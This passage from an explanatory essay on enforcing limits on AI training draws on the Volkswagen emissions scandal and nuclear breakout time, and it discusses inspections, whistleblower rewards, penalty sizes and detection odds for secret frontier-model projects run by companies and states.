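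From 2008, Volkswagen cheated on emissions inspections by selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official test, partly from the movements of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by driving the cars with portable instruments, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. About 11 million cars had the software.

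Inspectors should therefore use their own instruments during normal operation, at times the company can't predict. However, the researchers could test an ordinary Volkswagen on the road without the company's permission, while inspectors have to know that a data centre exists and get access to it. Volkswagen could also repair or buy back its cars, but a government can't be sure it has recovered every copy of a model's weights.

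### Who would report a violation?

A large secret project depends on many people keeping quiet. If each of the 287 contributors OpenAI named for GPT-4 had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. In reality, the chances aren't independent, especially in a team chosen for its loyalty.

Spreading a project over many sites makes leaks harder to prevent, because the evader needs people to buy, install and repair the machines. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even against AI development that uses many small clusters, which inspectors would struggle to find. Rahman agrees about companies but expects whistleblowing to have little effect on states, whose employees may be beyond the reach of a foreign reward scheme. Rahman rates a chip registry that checks locations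 more highly, with high effectiveness against companies and medium against states.

Rewarding informants could help expose evasion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. A bill that the Senate passed in 2026 would create a similar programme for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman wants one for illegal training too.

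Penalties have to be large if the chance of detection is low. Suppose a secret model is worth $1 billion to a company that has a 20% chance of getting caught. If the company cares only about money, it will break the rule unless the fine is more than $5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small. The threat of prison might deter managers more. But Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, and an American court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison, so severe penalties may not deter people who expect to get away with it.

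Hobbyists seem almost certain to break the rules, while an American company seems very unlikely to train a frontier model in secret. The most worrying possibility is a state with around 10,000 hidden chips, which could make a lot of progress before anyone noticed.

### Breakout time

Arms control experts call the time between a breach and a dangerous result "breakout time." For nuclear weapons, it usually means the time a country needs to produce enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran keep some of its centrifuges, but American officials estimated that it would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The purpose was to give other governments time to detect a breach and respond.

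An AI rule that misses some violations could be useful for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a state has 10,000 hidden H100s, so its breakout time is about ten months. Other governments have only a 20% chance of detecting the project each month, and they need three months to respond. They therefore have to detect it within the first seven months. Their chance of doing so is about 79% (1 − 0.8⁷), so the state would probably fail to finish the model.

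If training became three times as efficient, the breakout time would fall to just over three months, leaving governments almost no time to detect the project. An evader who started with a capable existing model could finish even sooner.

The calculation is also much less certain for AI than for uranium. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. An unfinished model might also help its developers finish it, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make it faster to produce the rest. Governments would therefore want a wide margin, which they could get by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous and by reducing the number of unmonitored chips. However, a lower limit would also prohibit more harmless models.
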